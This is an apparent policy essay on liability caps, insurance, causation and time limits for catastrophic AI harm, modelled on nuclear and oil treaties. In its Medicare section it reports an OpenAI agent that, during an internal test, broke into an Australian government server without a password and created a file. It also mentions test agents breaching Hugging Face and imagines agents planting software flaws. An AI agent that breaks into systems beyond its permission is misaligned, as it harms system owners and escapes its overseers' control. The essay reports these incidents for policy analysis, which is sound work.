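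Flat-priced insurance still has one benefit, which is that a developer won't pay a $1.5 billion premium to release a model that earns only $1 billion. But because the insurance shifts losses to the insurer, it can make developers less careful about accidents they could have paid for themselves, a problem called moral hazard. Halving a 1% chance of a $40 billion loss is worth $200 million to an uninsured developer and nothing to one whose flat-priced policy covers the whole loss.

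Compulsory insurance therefore improves care only if insurers can observe how careful the companies they insure are. Shavell's example is an electricity company with a nuclear plant. If the insurer can't tell how well the company trains its reactor operators, insurance weakens the company's reason to train them well. An AI insurer could check whether a developer had installed a particular safeguard, but would find it harder to judge whether managers took an alarming test result seriously.

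Trout argues that a cap need not make developers less careful, because their assets already limit what they pay, and that a cap set well above those assets, with compulsory insurance, would be an improvement. The table tests his claim on the same precaution, leaving out the small effect of premiums on the developer's assets.

| Rule | Precaution saves the developer, millions of dollars | Does it spend 600 million? |
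|---|---|---|
| Unlimited liability, no insurance | 250 | No |
| Unlimited liability, $150 billion of flat-priced insurance | 250 | No |
| Unlimited liability, $150 billion of risk-priced insurance | 1,000 | Yes |
| $150 billion cap, fully insured at a flat price | 0 | No |
| $150 billion cap, fully insured at a risk-based price | 750 | Yes |

Trout is right that a cap with risk-priced insurance can work better than unlimited liability without insurance, but the improvement comes from the insurance. Unlimited liability with the same insurance works better still. If the precaution cost $800 million, it would be worth taking, but a developer with the cap would refuse to pay for it. With flat-priced insurance, the capped developer has no financial reason to take the precaution at all.

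The cap also has to be higher than what the developer could lose. Trout's example of a $200 billion cap would be high enough for a startup. But Alphabet and Microsoft have hundreds of billions of dollars in net assets, so their owners might have more than $200 billion to lose. If they do, the cap would give them less incentive to be careful than unlimited liability would.

The insurance market is even further from what Trout's plan requires. If a developer could buy only $500 million of cover, the precaution would lower a risk-based premium by just $2.5 million. A high cap would then do little to make a developer with $50 billion to lose either more or less careful.

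### Alternatives to compulsory insurance

Strict liability makes the judgment-proof problem worse in one respect. Under a negligence rule, a developer that takes the required precaution owes nothing if an accident happens anyway. The precaution therefore saves the developer its whole expected liability of $500 million, rather than the half it would save under strict liability. That is still less than the precaution's $600 million cost. But a developer with $70 billion to lose would save $700 million under negligence and only $350 million under strict liability, so it would have a financial reason to take the precaution only under negligence. This advantage depends on courts being able to tell afterward which precautions the developer should have taken. The drafters of the nuclear treaties doubted that courts could do this for reactors.

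A government could also require developers to hold a minimum amount of assets before they train a frontier model. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, shows that this can work better than compulsory insurance when insurers can't observe how careful a company is, because the company's own money stays at risk. However, it excludes companies that could pay for the harm they are likely to cause but not for the worst case. In the example, a developer that took the precaution would cause an expected loss of $1 billion, but a $200 billion asset requirement would exclude even a careful startup that could pay $1 billion every year.

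### What happened in the nuclear and oil industries

Economists have tried to measure what the American cap on nuclear liability is worth to reactor owners, usually by estimating the expected damage above the cap. Suppose the worst accident would cost $100 billion, of which the Price-Anderson system would pay about $16.3 billion. If such an accident happens once in 100,000 years of reactor operation, the uncovered loss averages $837,000 per reactor per year; if it happens once in 10,000 years, the average is $8.4 million. Published estimates have ranged from under $1 million to more than $20 million per reactor per year, largely because nobody knows the chance of a very large accident.

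These estimates don't measure whether owners took less care. They can also overstate the subsidy, since an owner with $10 billion in assets could not have paid victims the other $83.7 billion even without the cap.

The evidence about what nuclear insurers did is better. American Nuclear Insurers, the pool that covers claims by outside victims, sends specialized engineers to inspect plants and shares their recommendations with the owners. The nuclear companies' mutual insurer requires its members to join the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which the industry set up after the Three Mile Island accident. INPO inspects plants and spreads good practice. Trout recounts one case in which a company ignored warnings and INPO took them to the company's board and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. The chief executive and chief operating officer lost their jobs.

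This shows that an industry with capped liability can regulate itself, but not that insurance was the cause. The regulator could also shut a plant down, and one company's accident could turn the public against every reactor. Trout himself lists peer pressure, fragile public trust and the threat of regulation among the reasons self-regulation worked.

Tankers also became much safer under a cap. Spills of more than 700 tonnes fell from about 25 a year in the 1970s to about two a year in the 2010s. Governments raised the liability limits during this period, but they also required double hulls and inspected more ships in port, and navigation improved. The United States had stricter liability rules, but the 1990 law that raised shipowners' liability there also required double hulls, so the two effects are hard to separate. Because insurers and oil companies paid for most spills, regulation probably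 did more to reduce spills than the shipowner's own liability did.

Evidence from other industries supports at least part of Shavell's argument. Trout cites studies of environmental damage that found strong signs that companies take less care when they can't pay for the harm they cause. One of them, Judson Boomhower's 2019 study of oil drilling, found that an insurance requirement can improve outcomes. But drilling accidents are much more common than AI catastrophes, so their risk is much easier to price.

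### Can insurers act as regulators?

In *Outsourcing Regulation*, Ben-Shahar and Logue (2012) argued that private insurers can sometimes encourage safe behaviour better than governments can. Insurers already collect information about risks and lose money if they misjudge them. The law professors Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz, prominent critics of this view, accept that insurers sometimes make customers safer but doubt that it happens often.

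Critics point out that insurers may underprice a risk to win customers. An insurer that pays for safety research also helps competitors who paid nothing. Insurers that make strict demands can lose customers to other companies. Some insurers have helped customers avoid liability through superficial safety measures or by keeping damaging information secret.

In 2024, Trout claimed that none of these obstacles would apply to catastrophic AI risk. Insurers would have to pool their money, so they wouldn't compete, and customers would have to buy the insurance, so they couldn't leave. His more cautious 2025 paper says that insurers are unlikely to regulate developers well by default, and that governments would need to design an insurance requirement to encourage a single specialist insurer, preferably a mutual. The law should also bar a developer from insuring itself entirely through its own subsidiary,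 since that would transfer no risk.

Van der Merwe and colleagues suggest that the companies most eager to release models may be the ones that most underestimate the danger. A single insurer could partly solve this problem by charging a premium, which makes even an overconfident developer pay now for a risk it doesn't believe in. But an insurer with no competitors could also set the wrong price for years without losing a customer.

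### Losses that nobody can pay

No insurer could cover every loss that an AI catastrophe might cause. In Noema magazine, law professor Gabriel Weil gives the example of an AI system that kills a million people. The damages would bankrupt the developer and exhaust any plausible insurance, so the developer would have no further financial reason to prevent a larger disaster.

Weil's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* proposes making developers pay for the risk of a catastrophe before one happens. If a model causes a small accident that points to a much larger danger, a court would add punitive damages to the ordinary compensation. Weil explains in *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages* that he wants developers to expect liability roughly equal to the harm they expect to cause.

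Suppose a model has a 0.1% chance of causing a $1 trillion loss, an expected loss of $1 billion. If the model also has a 10% chance of causing a small accident of the same kind, punitive damages of $10 billion for that accident would make the developer expect to pay $1 billion. If the chance of a small accident is only 1%, the damages would have to be $100 billion, which a developer with $50 billion can't pay.

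The main objection is that a catastrophe may come without a smaller accident first. Weil accepts this in an article for the Institute for Law & AI. He also concedes, in *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, that developers might learn to prevent the small accidents without making the large one much less likely. He would therefore set higher damages where precautions against the small accident would also reduce the larger risk. A court would then have to estimate how closely the two risks are linked. In a case over the July 2026 breach of Hugging Face, for instance, it would have to decide how much a break-in by test agents revealed about the chance of a far worse attack.

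Trout thinks courts' estimates would be too erratic to guide developers, who might spend money on lawyers instead of safety. He also warns that punitive damages for harm that hasn't happened could violate the constitutional right to due process. Any treaty with a cap would need an exception for punitive damages. Weil has since added insurance to his framework. Harvard College (2026) announced a talk in which he was to combine punitive damages with strict liability and insurance requirements that rise as models gain dangerous capabilities.

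Trout proposes a government indemnity. Developers would pay the government a fee for each large training run, and the government would cover losses that private insurers won't.

1. A government agency estimates how much harm various disasters would do.
2. Every year, it asks experts, including the developers, how likely each disaster is. They also predict how the others will answer.
3. The agency pays more for answers that turn out to be more common than the group predicted. In theory, an expert who believes that most of the others are honest earns the most by being honest too.
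4. The agency sets the fee from these estimates. It can leave out a developer's own answer when calculating that developer's fee.

The fees would help pay for safety research through a matching formula that favours projects with several backers. For example, the government would add $12 million if four developers each gave a project $1 million, but nothing if one developer gave the full $4 million.

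The American nuclear programme set each plant's fee by multiplying its maximum power by a fixed rate. As Trout points out, an owner could lower that fee only by building a smaller reactor, not by running it more safely. A fee based on risk would be an improvement, but Trout's own plan could have the same weakness. He recommends basing the fee on computing power, adjusted for more efficient training methods, and his sample survey question covers only how dangerous a model trained with a given amount of computing power would be. Unless the experts also assess each developer's precautions, careful and careless developers who use the same computing power would pay the same fee.

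The main objection is that honest experts can still be wrong. If they put the chance of a $1 trillion disaster at 0.01%, the fee would be $100 million, and if they put it at 1%, the fee would be $10 billion. But the fee doesn't depend on anyone being able to pay afterward, so it would give developers a reason to avoid even a disaster too large for the government to compensate the victims.

*Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman 2025) proposes making the rest of the industry pay any damages the responsible developer can't. The proposal is based on American state funds that use other insurers' money to pay an insolvent insurer's customers. Each developer's share would depend on how risky it is, which a formula might estimate from its computing power, the size of its models and its AI revenue.

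Suppose four developers can each lose at most $50 billion, and one of them causes the $200 billion loss. It and the other three each pay $50 billion. The $600 million precaution still saves the first developer only $250 million, so it won't pay for the precaution on its own. But the precaution also saves each of the others $250 million. They could pay $200 million each for it and still save $50 million each, or they could press the first developer to take it. Friedman expects developers to agree on safety standards and audits for this reason, and suggests an antitrust exemption to allow such agreements.

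This depends on competitors being able to see and change what happens inside each other's companies. Developers guard their training methods closely, and a company that has taken every reasonable precaution could owe billions for a rival's mistake. Friedman's proposed formula doesn't help much, because it measures a company's size better than its care. The industry also couldn't cover a loss on the scale of the COVID-19 pandemic.

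Developers may take greater risks if their competitors share the cost. Friedman would limit this moral hazard by making the responsible developer pay everything it can before the others pay anything. He then suggests exceptions, for example for a developer close to a major safety breakthrough. Such an exception would bring back the moral hazard, because almost any leading developer could claim to qualify.

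### Should the government stand behind the developers?

In November 2025, OpenAI's finance chief suggested that the federal government might guarantee loans for AI infrastructure, then said the company wasn't seeking a guarantee. Critics objected that the owners would keep the profits while taxpayers bore the losses. They could object to a government backstop for liability on the same grounds.

In an opinion article for RedState, Donald Kendal of the Heartland Institute, a free-market think tank, suspects that AI developers want a cap and may be calling for regulation in the hope of receiving protection from liability in return. He admits there is "scant evidence" of such a plan but points to precedents. For example, after lawsuits threatened the supply of vaccines, the United States moved many injury claims into a federal compensation programme and gave manufacturers considerable protection.

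Trout replies that the government is already the insurer of last resort. It can't credibly promise to abandon disaster victims or let a critical industry collapse, so it might as well charge for the protection in advance. Governments paid farmers after Chernobyl though they had no legal duty to, and Japan kept TEPCO solvent after Fukushima. These cases show that states will probably help victims, but they don't show that states have to rescue shareholders.

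Whether a government backstop subsidizes developers depends on how large the loss must be before the government starts paying. If it pays only after the developer has lost its whole $50 billion, the money goes to victims who would otherwise receive nothing, and the developer has as much to lose as before. If it starts paying at $20 billion, it protects $30 billion of the owners' money. At a 1% chance of disaster, that protection is worth $300 million a year, and the $600 million precaution now saves the developer only $100 million. Charging the developer a fee would return some of the subsidy to taxpayers, but it would make the developer more careful only if the precaution lowered the fee.

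A government could instead protect developers from liability if they follow approved safety standards. Van der Merwe and colleagues warn that this would give developers less reason to exceed the standards, when nobody knows enough about AI safety to set standards that will stay right for long.

Trout would give his indemnity programme an expiry date, or make developers take on more of the risk over time. The Price-Anderson Act also had an expiry date, but Congress has extended it repeatedly since 1957, most recently in 2024 for another 40 years.

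## What would count as damage, cause and a timely claim in an AI treaty?

Liability makes a developer careful only about losses that victims can claim for. If an AI treaty covered deaths but not computer break-ins, it would give developers no reason to prevent break-ins, however high the liability cap. States would also have to decide what victims must prove and how long they have to sue. The nuclear and oil treaties settle these questions for radiation and oil, which leave physical traces, whereas an AI model may leave no trace that a victim can see.

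### How nuclear damage came to include lost income

The 1963 Vienna Convention covered death, injury and damage to property, and left other losses to national law. After Chernobyl had shown how large those losses could be, governments added five categories to the Vienna Convention and the CSC in 1997, covering what the IAEA describes as harm to the environment, preventive measures and economic loss. The amended Paris Convention has almost the same list. Victims can claim for:

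- death or injury
- damage to property
- income they lose because of their own injury or property damage
- the cost of restoring a significantly damaged environment
- income they lose because their business depends directly on that environment
- reasonable preventive measures, and any further loss these cause

National law determines how much victims receive under the last four headings, but the Nuclear Energy Agency explains that a state can't leave out any of the four. If radiation contaminates the dairy farmer's pasture, she can claim for the damage and for the milk she can't sell. If her pasture is clean but the authorities ban all milk from the district, she can claim for her lost sales, provided the court finds the ban reasonable.

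The rules on lost income are narrow. A fisherman can claim for the income he loses when fish are contaminated, even though the fish in the sea aren't his property. A shop that sells him supplies can't claim, because the agency considers its loss too remote. A hotel must show that it is close to the contaminated beach and that its business depends on guests using the beach. Losses caused by fear alone don't qualify, so if a ship carrying nuclear material runs aground and tourists stay away, the hotels receive nothing unless radiation escapes.

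### How the oil Funds test lost income

The nuclear definition of damage draws on the 1992 CLC, which covers contamination outside the ship and, even if no oil escapes, reasonable preventive measures. As the *Erika* case showed, the CLC compensates for harm to nature itself only by paying for reasonable restoration.

Many victims of a spill lose income although the oil touched nothing they own. The IOPC Funds pay them only if there is a close enough link between the contamination and the loss. They consider:

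- how near the business is to the contamination
- how much it depends on the affected coast or fishing ground
- whether it could have found other supplies or customers
- whether it is an integral part of the area's economy

Suppose a seaside hotel normally takes in 100,000 euros in a summer. After a spill it takes in 60,000, but it saves 10,000 on food and cleaning. If the hotel passes the tests, the Funds pay it 30,000 euros. The laundry that washes its sheets would usually receive nothing, because it sells to the hotel and not to tourists.

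Distance would be a poor test for AI. If an agent disables a data centre in Ireland, a clinic in Kenya that keeps its records there may have to close, while the shop next door to the data centre loses nothing. A treaty could instead base the test on whether the claimant used the disabled system and how quickly it could have switched to another.

### What should trigger an AI treaty?

The proposals for Critical AI Occurrences and the ARCH Act both limit special liability to very large or dangerous events. The nuclear and oil treaties instead cover only certain sources, such as licensed reactors and tankers. They set no minimum loss, so the victim of a small leak has the same right to claim as the victim of a large one. An AI treaty could likewise limit its scope to frontier models and certain kinds of damage.

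A minimum amount of damage would keep out small claims but treat similar victims very differently. If the threshold were $1 billion, victims of an attack that caused $990 million in damage would have no claim under the treaty. A developer facing claims slightly above the threshold would have a strong incentive to dispute enough of the damage to bring the total below it.

The result would also depend on what counts as one incident. Suppose an agent breaks into four government agencies, and each agency spends $400,000 responding. With a $1 million threshold, the agencies could claim only if the four break-ins counted as one incident. Under the nuclear rule, they probably would if a single fault in the agent caused all four. A threshold makes more sense for a top-up fund, which pays only when the damage exceeds the developer's share anyway.

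Any version of the treaty should cover deaths, injuries and physical damage. Market losses are much harder to include. If an AI attack stops a bank from making payments, a customer charged a late fee has a small loss that is easy to trace. The bank's shareholders may lose far more, but their losses are harder to trace to the attack because share prices fall for many reasons. Shareholders' claims could also use up money meant for injured people.

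The nuclear treaties avoid part of this problem by excluding losses caused by false rumours that radiation has escaped. An AI treaty couldn't use the same rule, because a false rumour may be the very thing the model produced. The simplest solution would be to exclude all losses from falls in market prices, even though some investors would have good claims.

### The Medicare portal as a test

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent broke into a website that publishes statistics from Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. The agent was researching medical spending in an internal test, without the usual safeguards of a public model. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from documents tabled in the Australian parliament. After failing to get non-public data from another Australian institution, the agent found a way to run commands on the Medicare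 server without a password. It read parts of the program files and created a small test file.

OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records. The non-public material it viewed was aggregate statistics and internal file names, according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. Head Topics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* reports that the prime minister called the hack minor.

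The incident still cost Australia money. Staff at Services Australia, the agency responsible for the portal, spent several days confirming the weakness and securing the system, and the government set up a task force and a review. The table gives a rough judgment of which costs Australia could recover under four definitions of damage.

| What the treaty counts as damage | What Australia could claim |
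|---|---|
| Death, injury and property damage | Probably nothing |
| The same, plus measures to prevent such damage | Probably nothing |
| Unauthorised access to computers as well | The investigation and the cost of securing the portal |
| Any economic loss | Possibly the task force and the review too |

Adding preventive measures to the list doesn't help Australia by itself. Under the nuclear treaties, these measures must prevent or reduce nuclear damage. If an AI treaty covered only injury and property, most of the response to this break-in would not have prevented anything the treaty counted as damage. States that want to recover such costs would have to list unauthorised access separately.

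Even then, Australia should recover only reasonable costs. If it replaced an old portal with a much better one, it would be fair for Australia to pay for the improvement. A threshold near the ARCH Act's $1 billion would exclude the whole incident.

Near misses need a separate rule. The nuclear treaties cover the cost of precautions against a "grave and imminent" threat, which the IAEA interprets as requiring a credible basis for expecting a release with severe consequences. An AI treaty could use the same test if thieves stole the weights of a model that could help design a pathogen. The authorities could then claim the cost of tracing the copies and warning laboratories, without waiting for an attack. But a government that strengthened its computer security against AI in general would have to pay for that itself.

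### From the model to the harm

Under the Paris Convention, the victim must prove that the nuclear incident caused the damage. With AI, the victim may not know that a model was involved. Services Australia did not detect the break-in by OpenAI's agent. OpenAI's security team had documented it by 12 August, after searching records of billions of test and training runs, and emailed the agency on 10 September. If OpenAI had kept quiet, Australia might never have known whom to hold responsible. Computertrends' *Austrálie zpřísňuje dohled nad umělou inteligencí po průniku agenta OpenAI* notes that Australian law let companies decide whether to disclose such incidents.

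Once victims have identified the model, they have to link its output to their loss. Courts usually apply the "but for" test, which asks whether the harm would have happened without that output. The link is fairly easy to prove when an agent's commands appear in the records of the computer it attacked, but much harder when a criminal asked a model for advice, because he might have found the same advice in a textbook.

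A victim's weak security can also contribute to a loss. The nuclear treaties favor victims when damage has more than one cause. If a nuclear incident and an ordinary accident together cause damage that nobody can reasonably separate, the operator pays for all of it. National law may reduce compensation if the victim was grossly negligent, but not if the victim was only careless. Under similar rules for AI, an agency that carelessly failed to update a portal could still claim in full for an attack through it, but would have less reason to keep its systems updated.

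Often a person causes the harm by misusing the model. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) argues that AI companies should remain responsible for misuse by others. It cites nuclear operators, which it says are liable for harm caused by third parties if the operators fail to provide adequate security. The Paris Convention is stricter. The Nuclear Energy Agency confirms that an operator can't escape liability by blaming a third person, even if it could not have foreseen or prevented what that person did. Under the rule the paper describes, a victim would have to show that security was inadequate, which is close to proving fault.

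If an AI treaty copied the Paris rule, a developer couldn't argue that a criminal's decision to attack relieved it of liability. The victim would still have to prove that the criminal used the model and that the model made a difference.

### What courts learned from radiation and cancer

A cancer caused by radiation normally looks like any other cancer. Doctors can't usually tell what caused a particular patient's illness, but they can estimate how much a dose of radiation raised the risk. If $r_0$ is the risk without the exposure and $r_1$ the risk with it, the share of cases due to the exposure is roughly

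$$q = \frac{r_1 - r_0}{r_1}$$

Suppose radiation raises a group of workers' risk of a cancer from 4% to 5%. Then $q$ is 20%. Of every 100 workers in the group who develop the cancer, about 20 would not have developed it without the radiation, but nobody knows which 20.

In most civil cases, a claimant has to show that the defendant more likely than not caused the harm. If the only evidence is statistical, $q$ must be above 50%, which means the exposure must have more than doubled the risk. *Liability for Solar Geoengineering*, by Horton, Parker and Keith, cites English cases in which courts accepted a doubling of risk as proof. In *Fairchild*, a case about an asbestos-related cancer, the House of Lords required only a "material increase in risk". In litigation over Minamata disease, a form of mercury poisoning, Japanese courts awarded compensation in proportion to the probability that the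 defendant had caused the illness.

Two compensation schemes for nuclear workers show how to apply such estimates to large numbers of people. Since 2000, the United States has compensated nuclear weapons workers with cancer if radiation at work was at least as likely as not to have caused it. The scheme uses the top of the range of estimates to give workers the benefit of the doubt. If records are too poor to estimate a group's radiation doses, the government can presume that radiation caused certain cancers in that group.

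The British nuclear industry's scheme pays workers with cancer according to the probability that radiation at work caused it. It pays nothing below 20%, then a quarter, a half and three quarters of the full amount as the probability rises, and the full amount from 50%. The scheme spares many workers a lawsuit they would lose, because few occupational doses double the risk of cancer.

### One attack under different rules

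Suppose a model raises the yearly chance of one type of attack from 2% to 5%. One attack occurs and causes $100 million of damage, but nobody knows whether the attackers used the model. The formula gives (5 − 2)/5, or a 60% chance that the attack would not have happened without the model.

| Rule | Award, millions of dollars |
|---|---|
| The victim must prove what happened in this attack | 0 |
| More likely than not, on statistics alone | 100 |
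| Presumption against the developer | 100, unless the developer disproves it |
| Payment in proportion to probability | 60 |
| Duty to produce logs | 100 if they show the model was decisive, 0 if they rule it out |

Proportional payment gives the developer the most accurate incentive. The model raises the yearly chance of a 100-million-dollar loss from 2% to 5%, so it causes three million dollars of expected harm a year. A developer that must pay 60 million after an attack also expects to pay three million a year. If it had to pay the full 100 million, it would expect to pay five million a year and might withhold a useful model.

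An all-or-nothing rule can also make the developer pay too little. If the model raised the chance of an attack only to 3.5%, the probability that it caused the attack would be about 43%. A victim with only statistical evidence would receive nothing, although the model would still cause 1.5 million dollars of expected harm a year. The same problem arises when several models add to the risk. If three developers' models each added one percentage point, each would have a 20% chance of being the cause. Under the all-or-nothing rule, no developer would owe anything, instead of the 20 million dollars each would owe under the proportional rule.

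The proportional rule is unfair to some individuals. A victim whose loss the model caused receives only 60% of it, and a victim who would have been attacked anyway receives the same share. The all-or-nothing rule has the same problem, since it pays both victims in full or pays neither.

The estimates are a bigger problem, because scientists have followed the health of people exposed to radiation for decades, but attacks with the help of frontier models are too new for comparable data. If the chance of an attack without the model was 3% instead of 2%, the probability that the model caused the attack falls from 60% to 40%. The award then falls from 60 million to 40 million under the proportional rule, and from 100 million to nothing under the all-or-nothing rule. The proportional rule is therefore less sensitive to bad estimates, though experts for each side would still argue over the percentages.

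### Why logs should come before statistics

A court should use statistics only when it lacks better evidence, which the developer often has. Tran (2026), in *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, explains that claimants are at a disadvantage because AI systems are opaque and involve many companies, and that some reforms would shift the burden of proof to developers and deployers. Under the European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, for example, a court can presume that a product was defective if the company fails to disclose relevant evidence, though the company can rebut that presumption.

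An AI treaty could combine these rules in the following order.

1. The victim shows that a model was plausibly involved.
2. The developer produces its records of the model's version, instructions and actions.
3. If the records settle the question, the court awards everything or nothing.
4. If complete records leave real doubt, the developer pays in proportion to the probability.
5. If the developer failed to keep or disclose the records, the court presumes that the model caused the whole loss.

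The last rule has to be strict. Suppose a developer's logs would show that its model caused the 100-million-dollar attack. If the developer owed only the proportional 60 million when the logs were missing, it would save 40 million by deleting them.

A large company, at least, can search such records. Anthropic reviewed hundreds of millions of conversation records after the Hugging Face breach and found no similar incidents on Australian sites, according to Infobae's *Australia obligará a OpenAI y a otras empresas de IA* (2026). But keeping every conversation for years would threaten users' privacy and give hackers a valuable target. Developers could delete the text of private chats sooner than their records of what agents do on other people's computers.

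A duty to keep logs doesn't help when a developer publishes its model's weights, because the developer has no records of what the model does on other people's computers. Presuming causation from missing logs would make the developer liable for almost any attack. For these models, the fairest available rule is probably to make the developer pay in proportion to the probability that its model caused the damage.

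Victims also need to know that an incident has happened before they can ask about it. In November 2026, Australia accepted 18 recommendations from its review of the Medicare incident. One was to "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026). According to Head Topics, companies that report on time would get some protection from penalties. That is a sensible reward as long as it doesn't reduce what victims can claim.

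### When should the clock start?

The liability treaties set very different time limits. Most combine a short period for victims who know about their loss with a final limit that applies even if they don't.

| Treaty | Short period | Final limit, from the incident |
|---|---|---|
| Vienna Convention of 1963 | Usually at least 3 years from discovery | 10 years |
| Paris and Vienna Conventions as amended | Usually at least 3 years from discovery | 30 years for death and injury, 10 for other losses |
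| CLC and Fund Convention | 3 years from the damage | 6 years |
| HNS Convention | 3 years from discovery | 10 years |
| Space Liability Convention | 1 year from the damage or from identifying the liable state | None |

The time limits for oil claims are short because people usually notice a spill within days. Harm from AI could appear that quickly or as slowly as a radiation cancer. An agent might shut down a power grid in minutes, or leave a flaw in software that nobody finds for years.

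The short period should therefore run from the day the victim knows, or should know, about the loss and which developer is responsible. In the Medicare case, Services Australia read OpenAI's email 84 days after the break-in. That delay would hardly matter with a three-year limit, but the agency learned of the break-in only because OpenAI had searched its records. If the period ran from the break-in, a developer could benefit from staying silent.

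A final limit is harder to choose. Suppose a developer releases a model in 2027, the model hides a flaw in a water company's software in 2028, and the developer withdraws the model in 2031. In 2040, criminals use the flaw to poison the water supply. A ten-year limit would expire in 2037 if it ran from the model's release and in 2038 if it ran from the day the model hid the flaw. The victims would have time to sue only if the limit ran from the model's last use in 2031, which would give them until 2041.

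For a model that the developer hosts, the best starting point for the final time limit on claims is the model's last use. The developer earns money from the model until then and can start the period by withdrawing it. Published weights may stay in use indefinitely, so their final limit has to run from release, as the ARCH Act's five-year limit does. States could still allow longer for deaths and injuries, as the nuclear treaties do.

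Insurers dislike long time limits for claims because they have to keep money in reserve for longer. When governments extended the limit for nuclear injury claims to 30 years, insurers were reluctant to cover claims made more than ten years after an accident, and some governments agreed to cover those later claims themselves.

The Paris Convention also lets a state extend the limits beyond 10 and 30 years, but only if it makes sure money is available for the extra time. Late claims can't reduce what earlier claimants receive. If an operator owes at most 700 million euros and victims who sued within the original limits are entitled to 650 million, those who sue during the extension share the remaining 50 million.

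AI insurers could protect themselves by covering only claims made while a policy is in force. A developer would then need to keep buying insurance after it withdrew a model, but it might have gone out of business by then. A treaty could require the developer to pay for that later cover in advance, while the model is still earning money. The developer would also have to keep its logs until the final deadline for claims, because an insurer that receives a claim in 2040 can't otherwise find out what a model did in 2028.

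## Would states join an AI liability treaty, and who would pay into its fund?

No government appears to have proposed a treaty that would make AI developers pay for damage in other countries. In September 2026, 22 political leaders, including those of Australia, Canada, Germany, Kenya and Singapore, jointly called for control of frontier AI. They want mandatory testing, common standards, shared reports of serious incidents and possibly a new United Nations institution, according to Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026). None of these demands concerns compensation. The leaders of the United States, China, Britain and France did not sign.

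### The law that applies without a treaty

The European Union tried to write special liability rules for AI and gave up. In 2022 the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive for claims based on fault. It would have let courts order AI companies to produce evidence and, under certain conditions, presume that the company's fault had caused the damage (Digital Policy Alert, *European Commission officially withdrew proposal for a Directive*). In February 2025 the Commission announced that it saw no prospect of agreement, and it withdrew the proposal that October (EAPIL, *European Commission Withdraws Proposals on Assignments of Claims and AI Liability*, 2025).

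US Vice-President JD Vance had criticised European AI regulation at a summit in Paris just before the announcement. But Verfassungsblog's *Anatomy of a Fall* (2025) points out that the proposal's future already looked doubtful, and a committee of the European Parliament had called it premature and unnecessary. This is a bad sign for a treaty, because twenty-seven countries with a shared legislature and court could not agree on rules of evidence, and a treaty would also need a cap, an insurance requirement and a fund.

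The EU did revise its Product Liability Directive, which makes manufacturers liable without proof of fault for harm from defective products. The new version covers software and AI, but it applies only to products that reach the market from 9 December 2026. Member states had until that date to change their laws, and in June many were behind schedule, according to Faegre Drinker (2026).

A patient injured when the power grid fails could claim under the directive if she can show that the AI agent was defective. The dairy farmer probably could not, because the directive excludes property used only for work, which would include milk for sale. The directive also doesn't require developers to carry insurance.

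An AI treaty with legal channeling and a cap would conflict with the directive, which lets victims sue manufacturers without a cap on damages. The directive makes an exception for nuclear accidents that international conventions cover, and the EU would have to add a similar one for AI.

In England, the farmer would have to rely mainly on negligence. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group of legal experts, has drafted a statement on how English law treats harm from AI. The taskforce expects contracts to settle most commercial disputes, according to Mondaq's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Consults On Draft Legal Statement*, but the farmer has no contract with any of the companies.

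The United States has no federal AI liability law. In September 2025, senators from both parties introduced the AI LEAD Act, which would let people sue over AI systems as defective products. Anthropic has drafted a different federal bill. It would let the government stop a model that poses an imminent risk of $1 billion in damage or of killing or seriously injuring at least 50 people, according to Truthout's *Anthropic Proposes AI Bill With 50-Death Threshold Before Models Can Be Halted*. The reported provisions don't address compensation for victims. President Trump has called warnings about AI a "hoax". At the state level, the ARCH Act is still only a model bill.

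### Tran's case for an international scheme

Tran argues that national laws like these suit AI poorly, because a company may train a model in one country, sell it in a second and harm people in a third. Tran sorts cross-border risks by their complexity and by how quickly governments must respond.

| | Fast response | Long time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Low complexity | Identifiable victims, measurable losses | Nuclear accidents |
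| High complexity | Financial crises, attacks on infrastructure | Environmental damage, slow erosion of public knowledge |

AI can cause harm in all four categories. The treaty design suits the top row best, because a court can identify the victims and calculate their losses. The grid failure belongs in the bottom row under Tran's scheme, but many of its victims could still prove what they lost. No fund could sensibly compensate people for living in a worse-informed society.

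Tran borrows strict liability, channeling, compensation funds and international risk-sharing from other fields, but doesn't combine them into a specific scheme and doubts that states would agree on one. The United States and China distrust each other, want to keep their lead or catch up, and may prefer to let other countries bear the risk. Tran also objects to using public money, though less when a government develops or deploys the AI itself.

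Since the 2004 amendments, the Paris Convention has given operators no exemption for natural disasters, but it still exempts them for armed conflict, hostilities and civil war. Tran wrongly says it gives no exemption for any of these.

The difference could matter more for AI than for reactors. If a country's military used a stolen model to shut down an enemy's power grid, a treaty with the Paris exception would give victims no claim against the developer. Governments rarely admit to cyberattacks, so courts would have to decide whether an attack by unknown hackers was an act of war.

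### What different states would gain

States that host developers and states that only use AI would want different things from the same rules.

| Rule | State that hosts developers | State that only uses AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cap | Its companies can estimate their worst bill | Its victims may recover less |
| Guaranteed payment | Its companies pay for more insurance | Its victims can collect from a bankrupt or distant developer |
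| One court, in the developer's country | Its companies keep familiar courts | Its victims have to sue abroad |
| Courts where the damage occurs | Its companies may face claims in dozens of countries | Its victims can sue at home |

States that use AI but don't develop it have the clearest reason to join, provided the liability cap is high. They have little influence over how developers build models, and some have courts that would struggle with a case against a foreign technology company. Homeland Security News Wire's *Who Is Accountable When AI Goes Global?* gives the example of cancer-detection software that misdiagnoses patients in poorer countries because its training data came from richer ones. But a treaty for catastrophes would not help these patients, and if their governments care more about such everyday harm, they may not think joining is worth the effort.

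Tran worries that minimum amounts like the Paris Convention's 700 million euros could exclude poorer countries. That shouldn't happen if the developer has to provide the money, because a country without developers would have nobody to insure.

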